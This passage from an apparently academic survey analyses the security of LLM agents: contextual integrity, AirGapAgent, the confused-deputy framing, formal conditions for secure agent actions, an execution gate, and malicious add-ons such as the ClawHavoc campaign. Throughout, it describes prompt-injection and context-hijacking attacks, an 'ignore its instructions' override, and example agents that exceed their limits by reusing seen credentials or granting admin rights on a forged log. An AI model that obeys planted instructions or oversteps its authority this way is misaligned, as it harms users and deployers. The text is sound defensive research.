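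Fifteen years later, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, set out the theory in four theses:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. Secrecy is not the goal, and sharing is not in itself a loss of privacy.
2. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context, such as health care, education or friendship.
3. Such a norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes.
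4. The norms themselves are open to moral evaluation, by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the context.

Several of her examples are about money. We don't ask our coworkers what they earn, but the tax authority requires us to report our income, and a landlord expects details of a tenant's finances. The type of information is roughly the same each time, but the recipient and the conditions change.

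The transmission principle, which is the condition on a flow of information, is the least familiar parameter. Examples include "with the subject's consent", "required by law" and "in confidence". Confidentiality in the everyday sense, where the recipient promises not to pass something on, is only one of many possible conditions.

In Monday's email, described this way, the sender is the employer, acting through the employee and her assistant. The recipient is the payroll contractor, the subjects are the staff, the information type is salary data, and the transmission principle might be "on the employer's instruction, and only for running the payroll". A pair in *R* records only a source and a destination. The fuller description rules out a transfer triggered by the contractor's own email, because the employer hasn't given the instruction, and data isolation misses this case. It also rules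 out the contractor receiving the salary data properly and then selling it.

Nissenbaum herself thinks the five parameters may be too few. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who has helped formalise the theory, urged her to add the *use* of the information, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Agents strengthen his case. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that sees an administrator's credentials while debugging on Day 1 and uses them on Day 5 for an unrelated check on a production system. Quite possibly no new person learns the password, but the agent has used a secret for a purpose nobody had approved, and a rule about who receives information describes that problem poorly.

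### AirGapAgent

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) turned contextual integrity into a design for an agent that holds a user's personal details and deals with a third party on her behalf, for example to book a restaurant table. The restaurant may need her phone number, but it shouldn't get her medical history. The attacker is the third party, who knows how the agent works, its task and the kinds of data it holds, but not the data itself. He can ask the agent one question.

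In the simplest design, a single model sees all the user's data and the restaurant's question, and decides whether answering is appropriate. The attacker can then change the apparent context, which Bagdasarian and colleagues call context hijacking. In one of their examples, the attacker claims that aliens are invading and that the agent must reveal the user's age to save the Earth. The model reveals the age after reasoning that doing so is "a small concession" in the circumstances.

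Theft of a user's data is harder to prevent than theft of a secret that the model should never reveal to anyone, because every piece of the user's data is appropriate to share in some context. For example, a doctor needs the user's medical history, so an attacker only has to persuade the model that it is talking to a doctor.

AirGapAgent separates the decision about what to share from the conversation. One model, the minimiser *M*, reads the user's task *t* and her full data *U* and selects the part that the task requires:

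*U*ₘᵢₙ = *M*(*t*, *U*)

A different model then talks to the restaurant and sees only *U*ₘᵢₙ. Since the minimiser never reads the restaurant's question *q*, no wording of *q* can influence its choice. The story about aliens may still convince the second model, but that model has no medical history to disclose. If a genuine third party needs something more, the agent asks the user, who can approve that one item.

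To test the design, Bagdasarian and colleagues generated 20 artificial user profiles with 26 fields each and tried them on tasks such as a doctor's appointment, a job interview and a restaurant booking. An ordinary agent built on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld. Under a one-question hijacking attack, it protected only 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97%. These were 2024 models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The argument that *q* can't reach the minimiser applies whatever the model, but it assumes that the user's task is trustworthy.

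The minimiser may still misjudge what the task requires. It is a language model, and Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal guarantees. The experiment also makes its job considerably easier by presenting information as 26 labelled fields, which real mailboxes don't have. The labels for which fields suit which task were generated automatically, without asking actual patients or diners, so the 97% score measures only agreement with those labels.

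Researchers have also simplified the theory. Bagdasarian and colleagues replace social norms with short "privacy directives", such as an instruction to share whatever helps with the task, and leave a proper analysis of norms to future work. The transmission principle is always that the agent shares on request. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue more broadly that work on language models adopts contextual integrity without its fundamental tenets. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that many projects reduce the theory to removing sensitive details from prompts. That approach would fail for the payroll, because deleting every salary would ruin Monday's legitimate transfer, and an email without salaries could still reveal to the wrong person that someone is about to lose her job.

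The design would work well for the office assistant's morning summary, because the minimiser sees only "summarise the supplier mail", and that task doesn't require the payroll file. On Monday the task is to send the file, so the minimiser would have to release it. If another email in the context then gave a false address for the contractor, the minimiser could not stop the agent from sending the file there. The Monday task therefore needs data isolation to limit where the agent can send data, as well as AirGapAgent to limit what it can reveal.

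### Is contextual security a new property?

Kim and colleagues list four security goals for agents: confidentiality, integrity, availability and contextual security. The last requires that the agent's context stay aligned with the user's intended task, and it governs which pieces of context the agent may use and which take priority. They trace the idea to contextual integrity but extend it from privacy to actions. Their reason for listing it separately is that confidentiality and integrity protect the secrecy and correctness of data, whereas an attacker can also manipulate the context in which the agent interprets that data. (Siu and colleagues use the same term differently, for all four of their properties together.)

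To test whether contextual security is a new property, we can look for an attack that violates it but neither confidentiality nor integrity. The alien invasion attack violates confidentiality, because a restaurant learns something it has no right to know. An email that makes the agent delete a file violates integrity, which Kim and colleagues define broadly enough that manipulating an agent into unintended actions with malicious instructions counts as a violation. If a manipulated context leads to no leak and no unintended action or output, it's hard to say what has gone wrong.

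For information flows, contextual security looks like a more detailed confidentiality policy. The definition of confidentiality has always included the word "authorised", and authorisation can depend on the task, the recipient's role or what happened earlier.

Computer scientists had written such policies long before agents existed. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) expressed parts of Nissenbaum's theory in temporal logic, which can be used to specify what must happen before and after a disclosure. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues report formalising all the privacy rules in two US laws, one on health information (HIPAA) and one on financial information. Some of these rules permit disclosures and others restrict them. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment, but the hospital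 generally needs the patient's authorisation to release psychotherapy notes. A disclosure complies if it satisfies at least one of the permitting rules that apply to it and all of the restricting ones.

Datta and colleagues explain that access control isn't enough to enforce such a policy, because when the data moves, the system may be unable to determine the sender's purpose or whether she will keep a promise to notify the patient later. Their solution is an audit in which an algorithm checks as much of the policy as the records allow and leaves the rest for a human auditor or until more information is available. This suits hospitals better than it suits an agent under attack, since an audit would discover stolen salary data too late to recover it.

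Contextual integrity goes beyond confidentiality in two ways. Its norms can require disclosure. Nissenbaum, as quoted by Zimmer, writes that information may be "allowable, expected, or even demanded to be revealed". A medical agent that hides a patient's allergy from the surgeon keeps the information confidential but breaks the norms of medicine. The policy itself can also violate the norms. If an employer authorised its assistant to sell salary data to advertisers, the sale would not breach confidentiality, but it would probably violate the norms of employment. Neither case involves an attacker, which is a good reason to treat both as questions about what the policy should be, rather than as security properties.

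The separate name may still be useful, because a designer who reads only "confidentiality" might give the assistant one fixed list of permissions, and the attacks on agents exploit such lists.

### When the attacker runs the machine

The attacks described so far work through text. Forough and colleagues survey defences against an attacker who controls the infrastructure, such as a dishonest cloud operator who can inspect the computer's memory while the agent runs. Neither AirGapAgent nor a data isolation check would stop such an attacker, who can read the data without the agent sending it.

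Forough and colleagues survey defences from confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate a program and its data in a trusted execution environment that even the operating system and the hypervisor can't access. Remote attestation lets an outside party verify which code is running there before sending it any secrets. Cryptography can also protect data during computation, but Forough and colleagues put the overhead of the main methods at two to four orders of magnitude, too much for large models that people use interactively.

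The survey defines nine security goals:

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Input confidentiality | Prompts, retrieved documents and tool inputs stay secret before and while the model takes them in |
| Model confidentiality | Weights, system prompts and other proprietary material stay secret |
| Memory confidentiality | The KV cache, conversation history and stored memories stay secret |
| Execution integrity | The code and its running state are the ones that the relying party intended |
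| Tool-call integrity | Nobody controlling the infrastructure alters a tool call, and calls go out only under the intended policy |
| Message authenticity | Messages between agents, or from agents to tools, come from the claimed sender |
| Provenance | It is possible to establish where a message or result came from and which verified components influenced it |
| Freshness | Attestations, delegations and results are current and not replays of old ones |
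| Side-channel resistance | Timing, cache use and similar signals don't give secrets away |

Confidentiality is now split into three goals, which roughly follow the inventory of secrets, and side-channel resistance protects all three. The split makes sense because a system may protect one component and not another. An isolated model may still use a memory service or a tool outside the protected area, and Forough and colleagues warn that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the rest. Credentials have no goal of their own, although they presumably count as part of the agent's state.

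Suppose the company puts the whole office assistant inside a trusted execution environment. The cloud operator can no longer read the payroll file from memory. But the supplier's email still arrives as ordinary input, and the verified code still passes it to the model. If the model follows the instructions in it, the assistant sends out the salaries over an encrypted connection, and attestation correctly confirms that the right program sent them. Only tool-call integrity, which requires that calls go out under the intended policy, offers some protection. If that policy included the data isolation rule, the software would block the outgoing email, and the hardware would stop the cloud operator from switching off the check.

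## Integrity of instructions and actions

An attack on an agent can do damage without revealing a secret. For example, an employee might ask an AI office assistant to summarise her morning's mail, and the assistant might approve a disputed invoice because the supplier's email contained an instruction to do so. An auditor who checks only for tampered data will find nothing wrong. The auditor has to check whether the approval came from someone with the authority to order it, and here the employee had that authority but asked only for a summary.

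### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before language models, and Norman Hardy named it the "confused deputy" problem in a 1988 article. For example, everyone in an office might share a compiler (a program that translates code). The compiler records each use in a billing file, so it has permission to write to that file, but its users don't. One user asks the compiler to save his results and names the billing file as the destination. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write there, so the results overwrite the bills. The system checked the compiler's permissions correctly, but the user's were the ones that mattered.

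The 2026 position paper by Siu and colleagues describes indirect prompt injection as the confused deputy problem "in agent form", because the agent uses its own authority to carry out a request from a source that has none. The compiler received the file name from a known user, so a better design could have checked that user's permissions. That check is harder for an agent, because the supplier's sentence reaches the model inside one long text, and the model may not treat it as the supplier's request.

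The wording of a request doesn't establish whether the person who made it had the right to do so. For the position paper, one author reviewed all 45 injected tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks that test whether agents obey planted instructions, and found a plausible legitimate version of each. An order to email a user's passport and bank details to an outsider is theft if it comes from a web page, but the user might give the same order when applying for a visa through an agency. The exercise shows only that legitimate versions are possible, and a bank might still reasonably delay a $30,000 transfer split into payments under $10,000, whoever ordered it. But it undermines defences that judge authority from wording, which already have a poor record. According to the March 2026 framework of Siu and colleagues, existing filters come close to random guessing on harmless prompts that contain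 typical attack words.

### Four properties and five oracles

That framework expresses authority as conditions that a program could, in principle, check. It defines four properties, one of which is data isolation, the rule about where data may go. Source authorization requires the agent to follow only instructions from authenticated sources. Task alignment requires it to pursue a permitted objective that the user actually set. Action alignment requires each action to serve that objective.

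An agent can maintain task alignment while failing action alignment. For example, a user asks a cooking assistant to suggest recipes, and it switches on the microphone to hear which ingredients people in the kitchen mention. It is still working on recipes, but the request didn't authorise recording, so only action alignment fails. If it started browsing flight prices instead, task alignment would fail. Neither failure requires an attacker, so the framework covers cases that the NIST taxonomy excludes.

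Siu and colleagues use five oracle functions to state the properties exactly. An oracle function always gives the right answer, even if no one knows how to build it. Just before the assistant approves the supplier's invoice, the five functions would give the following answers.

| Oracle | What it determines | Answer for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| *H*ₚ | The objective *o*₀ that the user's prompt expresses | Summarise the supplier mail |
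| *H*ₜᵣ | Whether the steps so far serve *o*₀ | 1 (yes): the assistant has only searched and read the inbox |
| *H*ₐ | Whether the next action serves *o*₀ | 0 (no): a summary doesn't require an approval |
| *I* | Which inputs acted as instructions for the action | The sentence in the email |
| *L* | Which sources an input came from | The supplier |

Let *O* be the set of objectives that the agent may pursue, *Tr* the record of its steps so far, *S* the set of authenticated sources and *R* the set of permitted data flows. An action *a* is secure exactly when four conditions hold:

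1. *Task alignment:* *o*₀ ∈ *O* and *H*ₜᵣ(*Tr*, *o*₀) = 1.
2. *Action alignment:* *H*ₐ(*a*, *Tr*, *o*₀) = 1.
3. *Source authorization:* for every input that *I* identifies as an instruction behind *a*, and every source *s* of that input, either *s* ∈ *S* or *H*ₐ(*a*, *Tr*, *o*₀) = 1.
4. *Data isolation:* (*s*, *d*) ∈ *R* for every source *s* and every destination *d* of the data that *a* sends.

The invoice approval fails conditions 2 and 3, but it would pass if the employee had asked the assistant to approve the invoice. The formula also rules out the transfer that data isolation alone allowed, where the supplier is the payroll contractor and his own email triggers it. He is allowed to have the file, but sending it doesn't serve a request for a summary.

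Nobody can compute these oracles yet. Siu and colleagues call *I* an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. They also concede that *I* treats each input as either an instruction or not, although influence comes in degrees. Some harm would be possible even with perfect oracles. For example, an agent could copy a sensitive file into a code repository and later make the whole repository public. Each action may serve the task, but together they expose the file. Siu and colleagues accept that such sequences fall outside their conditions, and they don't claim that the four properties, which they drew from 87 papers on known attacks, are complete.

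### Jailbreaks and forbidden refunds

Source authorization does not prevent attacks by the user, who has logged in and is entitled to give instructions. Siu and colleagues classify these attacks under task alignment and distinguish two kinds. In a jailbreak, the user asks for something outside *O*, such as instructions for weaponising anthrax, which the agent should refuse no matter who asks. In direct prompt injection, the request is permissible in general but conflicts with the developer's instructions. For example, a customer may tell a support agent to ignore its instructions and explain the pricing algorithm, an explanation that an internal auditor might properly request.

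This identifies a property that a jailbreak violates, which NIST's misuse category didn't do. But it relies heavily on *O*, which Siu and colleagues describe in two ways. In one passage, the agent's safety training defines the boundary of *O*. A successful jailbreak is then hard to describe, because the model's compliance shows that its training didn't exclude the request. Elsewhere, *O* is an ideal that training only approximates. The second reading makes better sense, but it requires some person or institution to decide what belongs in *O*, and the framework doesn't specify who.

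The formula has a gap because direct prompt injection is defined by comparing the agent's steps with the *developer's* objective, but condition 1 compares them only with the user's. Suppose a developer limits refunds to $50 and a customer talks the support agent into paying $500. Refunds are a permitted kind of task, the steps and the action serve the customer's request, the customer has logged in, and refund requests normally go to the payment system. All four conditions hold, so the refund counts as secure although the developer forbade it. The pricing algorithm is better protected, because data isolation can keep the algorithm from reaching a customer. To close the gap, condition 1 would have to compare the steps with the developer's objective as well.

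*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes authorization security, which prevents actions that the user or the context doesn't permit, from overall safety, which prevents all harmful outcomes, including those of authorized actions. The $500 refund is a failure of authorization. An answer about anthrax is also a failure of authorization if somebody in charge of the agent has prohibited such answers. Otherwise it is a failure of safety, and possibly a much worse failure than the refund.

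### A condition that does nothing

The source condition in the printed formula adds nothing to action alignment. Write *P* for "the action serves the objective" and *Q* for "every source behind it is authenticated". Conditions 2 and 3 together then require

*P* and (*Q* or *P*).

If *P* is true, the bracketed expression is true whatever *Q* is. If *P* is false, the action has already failed condition 2. The whole expression is therefore equivalent to *P*, so deleting condition 3 would never change a verdict. Siu and colleagues still maintain that each of the four properties is necessary.

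In Siu and colleagues' example, a user tells a cooking assistant to order ingredients for tonight's dinner. The recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876", and the assistant pays with that card. Siu and colleagues call this a security violation because a web page chose the card, but they stress that task alignment and action alignment both hold. With those values, the formula's conditions 1 and 2 are satisfied, and so is condition 3, because *H*ₐ = 1. The example doesn't mention data isolation, but the order requires sending the page's ingredient list and the user's card details to the shop, so *R* presumably permits both. The formula would therefore classify the purchase as secure.

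The exemption in condition 3, "or *H*ₐ = 1", is there so that an agent can follow instructions such as the same recipe's direction to bake at 350°F. A user who asks an agent to follow a recipe wants it to use that temperature, even though the page has no more authority to set the oven than to choose a card. The formula would forbid this without the exemption, but the exemption also allows the page to choose the card.

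*H*ₐ could be set to 0 on the grounds that paying with a card the user didn't choose doesn't really serve her objective. This would give the right verdict, but condition 3 would still have no effect on it. *H*ₐ would also depend on who may choose the card, which source authorization was supposed to determine, and not only on whether an action is useful for dinner.

The framework's definition of indirect prompt injection has the same weakness. It requires both an unauthenticated source and an action that fails to serve the objective, so the card payment is not an injection either. Under this definition, a planted instruction that serves the task is never an attack, and a careful attacker would write that kind of instruction.

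Siu and colleagues offer some experimental support for giving action alignment so much weight. On AgentDojo, they report, a detector of injected prompts and a filter that limits the available tools reduced successful attacks by 86% and 88%, while defences that only marked off untrusted text or repeated the user's prompt reduced them by at most 28%. They count both the detector and the tool filter as approximations of *H*ₐ. That fits the tool filter, but the detector seems to belong with the input filters that look for instruction-like text, which they elsewhere class as attempts at source authorization. The detector also lowered the agent's success rate when no attack was under way, from 69.0% to 41.5%.

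### What the position paper changes

The abstract listed for ICLR 2026 under the framework's title calls source authorization ["authorized instruction following"] and contains no formula.

The body of the July 2026 position paper defines the four properties in words, without a corrected formula, but it changes the meaning of two terms.

Action alignment now means that an action serves the objective the agent is *currently* pursuing, whether or not that objective is authorised. If a planted instruction gives the assistant a new goal of approving the invoice, the approval satisfies action alignment but violates task alignment, because nobody with authority set the goal. Siu and colleagues add that satisfying action alignment has no security significance in such a case. Indirect prompt injection becomes a violation of source authorization, which occurs when the agent acts on a command from a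 source that the deployer hasn't authorised, even if the action also helps the user.

Under the new wording, the recipe page is not an authorised source, so its choice of card is a violation even though the dinner gets ordered. But the wording has no explicit exception for the oven temperature, which is also a command from the page. One could argue that the user authorised the page by asking the assistant to follow the recipe. Then the page would also be authorised to choose the card, unless her permission covered only some parts of the task. The definition needs a way to express that limit.

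The old formula also cannot simply use the new meaning of action alignment, because the exemption in condition 3 would then excuse any planted instruction whose action served the planted goal. Task alignment would be the only remaining safeguard.

The position paper doesn't apply its new definition consistently. In one example, a help-desk agent investigating why a user named Bob can't log in reads a forged log entry identifying him as an administrator. The agent changes its plan from investigating the problem to granting Bob administrator rights, and then grants them. The paper counts this last step as a failure of action alignment because it doesn't serve the investigation, but under the new definition the step passes because it serves the changed plan. The paper's terminology was also still changing. The abstract on its ICML conference page divides agent security into identity, task, trajectory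 and memory, and calls prompt injection an identity violation.

### From the user's intent to the tool call

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to a compiler in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code in the program it produces, and a secure agent should likewise preserve the user's intent through its plans, its tool calls and the effects of those calls. They identify where an attacker could break that chain and trace these weaknesses to two sources.

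Untrusted data can cause harm in three ways, and a separate property blocks each one. Instruction integrity prevents the agent from mistaking text in the data for the user's instructions. Data flow integrity prevents it from carrying data from one tool call into another where it doesn't belong. Judgment integrity prevents the data from biasing the agent's decisions, even when the data contains no instructions. Untrusted tools can also cause harm because they may do something other than what they advertise, and tool integrity blocks this.

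Instruction integrity requires every action to be causally attributable to an instruction from an authenticated user and not to injected content. If the user explicitly delegates to outside content, actions that follow from that content are authorised "within the delegated scope". For example, a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe authorises it to set the oven as the page directs, but not to pay with a card the page chooses. This definition gives the most sensible results of those so far, though someone still has to work out the scope from a request as short as "follow this recipe".

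Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are jointly sufficient. At each step, an agent reasons, constructs a tool call or executes one. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, and tool integrity protects the execution. When the agent constructs a call, instruction integrity protects the choice of tool, and data flow integrity protects the data in the arguments.

The division between instruction integrity and data flow integrity is less clear than the sufficiency argument suggests. The user wanted the assistant to place an order, so it called the right tool and only one argument, the card, was wrong. The detailed rules for data flow integrity concern sensitive data reaching unauthorised destinations, but the card details went to the shop, which was the correct destination. The case is covered only if instruction integrity extends to tool arguments, which its broad definition implies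 but the sufficiency argument does not. In another example, an instruction planted in a log file makes an agent add secret settings to a report. This is classified under data flow integrity alone, although the agent has also obeyed injected content.

They also assess eleven existing defences, six for agents in general and five for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework whose users install add-ons written by strangers. A defence is rated "full" if it provably enforces the property, and "partial" if it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker might get around.

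| Defence | Main mechanism | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | A language model removes injected text | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| PIA-Detection | A trained classifier finds injected text | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield | A language model checks calls against the task | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Written policies limit tool calls | Partial | Guaranteed only for what the policy specifies | None | None |
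| CaMeL | Plans the calls from the user's request alone | Full | Full | None | None |
| DRIFT | Checks calls against an initial plan | Can block departures from the plan | Partial | None | None |
| NemoClaw | Isolates the running agent | None | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw | Isolates tools and filters content | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SeClaw | Audits add-ons and applies rules | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
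| SafeClaw-R | Checks actions and replaces risky add-ons | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| SecureClaw | Audits, monitors and applies rules | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

No defence fully enforces judgment integrity or tool integrity. The general defences assume that tools are trustworthy, and most of the OpenClaw defences rely on rules and detectors that could miss an attack. The ratings come from reading how each system works, not from attacking it, and "partial" covers a wide range. Three OpenClaw systems have a mark in every column, but that doesn't make them safer than CaMeL, whose two guarantees hold by design. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's guarantee makes some tasks harder, because an agent that plans without seeing untrusted content struggles when the next step depends on what it reads.

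### Authority for each part of a call

A web page may properly influence some parts of a single tool call but not others. Santos-Grueiro (2026) bases a defence on this distinction in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, and uses the term "authority laundering" for the danger that text which should serve only as evidence gains the power to choose or trigger an action. For example, a coding agent may properly use the log of a failed software test to identify the broken file, but not to establish that a manager has approved the repair.

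In his system, the model only proposes a call. Before anything happens, an ordinary deterministic program, the gate, makes three separate checks.

**Fields.** A written policy classifies every field of the call. Untrusted text can't fill a protected field, such as the recipient or the approval status, unless trusted code has validated the value for that particular field. Santos-Grueiro calls such a validated value a typed release. With *W* for untrusted text, *D* for a typed release and *X* for a protected field, the rule is

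*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*.

For the dinner order, a release might let the recipe page fill the list of ingredients once trusted code has found each one in the shop's catalogue. The gate would reject card 9876 if there were no release for the payment field. The rule covers what influenced a value as well as where its characters came from. If text in the log leads the model to pick a tool from a trusted list, the tool's name is trustworthy text, but the choice still counts as coming from the log.

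Some fields hold material that changes things when a system runs it, such as a database command or a patch (a set of edits to code). The gate authorises the exact effect, which for a patch includes the version of the code it applies to, the files it changes, and their contents before and after. An approved patch therefore can't be reused on another version, where the same edits might have a different effect.

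**Invocation.** A call can be wrong even when every field is correct, because it shouldn't happen now or shouldn't happen twice. If the recipe page contains an instruction to repeat the order, the second order may be identical to the first. The gate therefore requires a permission to make the call, and each permission can be used only once.

All three authorisations must refer to one fixed description of the action, the manifest *m*, and any later change to the action invalidates them. Santos-Grueiro summarises the guarantee as

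Admit(*m*) ⇒ Fields(*m*) ∧ Effects(*m*) ∧ Invoke(*m*).

Exceptions for untrusted text apply to one field at a time, so allowing the page to influence the shopping list doesn't allow it to choose the card. Under Siu and colleagues' formula, a single judgment that the whole action was useful could justify everything in it.

### Tests of the gate

Santos-Grueiro first measured how often models propose calls they shouldn't make. In one adversarial test of openly available models, 196 of 300 proposals contained an unauthorised field. A prompt explaining the policy reduced this to 67. Commercial models accessed over the internet made 85 such proposals in 400 without the explanation and none in 400 with it. Prompting evidently helps a lot, but a defence that relied on it alone would have let through unauthorised fields in more than a fifth of the open models' proposals.

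He then tested the gate on 400 coding tasks in software repositories. The agent completed 231 safely. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 failed because the system couldn't parse the model's output and 61 because the proposed effect had no authorisation. In the remaining 35, the gate admitted an authorised change that didn't accomplish the task. He observed no escapes, meaning no actions that ran with an unauthorised field, effect or invocation.

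A second test ran 720 AgentDojo episodes under six conditions, with 199 safe completions. It also produced no escapes, but that result covers only the 204 calls that the full gate admitted. If those calls were a random sample, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The stronger argument for the gate is that it is a fixed program, which an attacker can't persuade. An escape means a breach of the written policy, so harmful actions that the policy wrongly permits don't count as escapes.

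A smaller comparison suggests that all three checks are needed. A simplified defence that tracked the origin of each argument stopped 12 of 20 attacks. One with permissions for each field but no record of spent invocations stopped 10, and one that recorded invocations but didn't check fields stopped 8. The full gate stopped all 20 and allowed all 6 legitimate actions. Santos-Grueiro built these cases to test particular weaknesses, so the numbers don't show how common each kind of attack is.

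Writing the policies is the difficult part. Policies for 24 kinds of action required classifying 149 fields. An audit of the first version found 18 mistakes, half of them serious, including approvals that depended on free text. These were corrected, but a company writing its own policies would presumably make similar mistakes, and the gate can't detect them.

Santos-Grueiro's guarantee applies only to actions that pass through the gate, and it assumes that the policy, the validating code and the computer running them are sound. He doesn't claim that an admitted action is a good one, that the validators catch every harmful effect, or that an outside service will carry out a request exactly once. For commercial models, he can verify what text his own software supplied, but not what influenced the output inside the provider's system.

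The gate also lets an agent quote untrusted text as evidence, and it cannot control what people do after reading that text. The office assistant could include the supplier's demand in its summary, and the employee might believe it and approve the invoice herself. The supplier would have deceived her, but the approval would still have come from someone with the authority to give it.

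## Integrity of tools and memory

A gate such as Santos-Grueiro's controls which calls an agent may make, but not what a tool does after receiving a call. It also can't verify whether a note in the agent's memory is true.

Qu and colleagues use *tool integrity* to mean that every software component that helps produce an action must keep to its declared interface and documented behaviour. While doing its advertised job, it must not read unrelated files, contact undisclosed network addresses, change stored data outside its documented scope or run additional commands. They give the example of an image-generation add-on whose hidden code reads the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other computers) and sends it to a remote server. This can happen even when the agent calls the right tool with the right details and the user receives the image.

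Many add-ons for agents are *skills*, folders that contain written instructions for the agent and sometimes scripts for it to run. Tool integrity is hard to enforce for skills because they declare their behaviour partly in plain English. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code-review skill that requests permission to read files and run shell commands. A shell command can do almost anything on a computer, so the skill could upload the source code without exceeding its permissions. That would contradict its written purpose, which is to produce a security report, but software can enforce permissions far more easily than a written purpose.

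### Four checks on an add-on

Suppose the finance employee's company installs a skill that turns invoices into spreadsheets. The developer signed it by combining a fingerprint of the files with his private key, so the company can confirm that the key is his and that the files haven't changed since he signed them. But the skill also sends a copy of every invoice to the developer's server. He wrote the code that does this before he signed, so the signature is valid. If a colleague deleted that code to protect the invoices, the signature check would fail.

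A signature settles only the first two of these four checks:

| Check | What it establishes | How a harmful add-on can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified file | These are the files that the publisher released | The publisher wrote the harmful code |
| Genuine publisher | The files come from the named account or company | The publisher is dishonest, or a thief controls the account |
| Honest description | The author built the add-on to do what the documentation says | It installs a package that an attacker later replaces |
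| Matching behaviour | What it does at run time stays within the description | The description discloses the harmful behaviour, but nobody read it |

Checking a tool's integrity means checking that it behaves as described. This doesn't protect users who approve a skill without reading what it does, a problem Liu and colleagues call the "consent gap".

Qu and colleagues note that analysing the code before installation can miss disguised behaviour, and that a sandbox (a restricted environment for running a program) can't stop harmful actions that its permissions allow. For example, if the invoice skill needs the developer's server to do the conversion, the sandbox has to let it send the invoices there. They also suggest running tools in a monitored environment to see what they do. This would catch a skill that steals data every time it runs, but Liu and colleagues found skills whose harmful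 code runs only under particular conditions, which might not occur during a short test.

### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw users get many of their skills from ClawHub, a marketplace that was open by default to uploads from anyone, according to The Hacker News (2026). *ClawHavoc* (2026), published by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the site. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov carried out the audit with the help of his own OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. They found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the total, and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which they named ClawHavoc.

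The campaign's skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and similar tools. Their documentation included a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners can't open. On a Mac, the user had to paste in a command that downloaded software for stealing passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

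*ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the security company Antiy, reports that the attackers registered as ClawHub developers. If the marketplace had signed every upload, the malicious skills would have had valid signatures too. The Mac malware had an "ad hoc" signature, which can show that a file is unmodified but doesn't identify who made it.

Qu and colleagues use ClawHavoc as their main real-world case for tool integrity, but it fits the definition imperfectly. Although the typical ClawHavoc skill failed the check for an honest description, its code didn't need to do anything hidden, because users followed its documentation and installed the malware themselves. Sandboxing the skill would not have stopped malware that users ran outside the sandbox.

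Two of the six malicious skills outside the main campaign offered what looked like a working search tool for a betting market, but the search function also contained a command to download and run whatever the attacker's server supplied. When Koi queried the server, it returned code that would give the attacker remote control of the machine. A reviewer who found the command could see that it ran outside code, but could not know what the server would send later.

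Koi gives no formal criterion for "malicious" and sells protection against such software. But it published the names of all 341 skills, and The Hacker News reports that a second group, OpenSourceMalware, flagged the same campaign. By 16 February 2026, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills on a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700. Citing Koi, Qu and colleagues attribute over 1,000 malicious skills to ClawHavoc alone, which is more than the 824 Koi counted in total.

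### What the skill audit counted

Liu and colleagues carried out a much larger audit of two other marketplaces in December 2025. They collected 42,447 skills, then removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and skills whose files had disappeared. They reported that 26.1% of the remaining 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability.

Their scanner searched each skill's instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, such as code that sends data to an outside address. A separate toolkit looked for signs such as hidden text and embedded passwords. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each of the 12,847 skills that either tool had flagged and judged whether it was vulnerable. The final count of vulnerable skills was 8,126.

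Liu and colleagues used "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous whatever the author intended. They divided the flagged skills by their most serious pattern:

| Severity | Share of all skills | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5.2% | Hidden instructions, disguised code, collecting credentials |
| Medium | 8.1% | Sending data to an outside address, using administrator rights |
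| Low | 12.8% | Not fixing the version of a package the skill depends on |

Almost half of the 26.1% are therefore skills that show only poor security practices. Liu and colleagues describe the high-severity group as likely malicious, which seems too strong, because when they manually reviewed the 87 riskiest skills, they found clear signs of malice in 23. The others might have been malicious or just carelessly written.

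To test the method, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and judged 63 of them vulnerable. The automated system found 52 of those and wrongly flagged 8 others, some of them legitimate security tools. This is fairly good agreement, but only about what the files contain. Liu and colleagues ran only 25 of the skills they were most confident about, and 72% of those behaved in an exploitable way. The 26.1% figure is therefore mostly evidence of patterns that need review, and only weak evidence of how often skills break tool integrity when they run.

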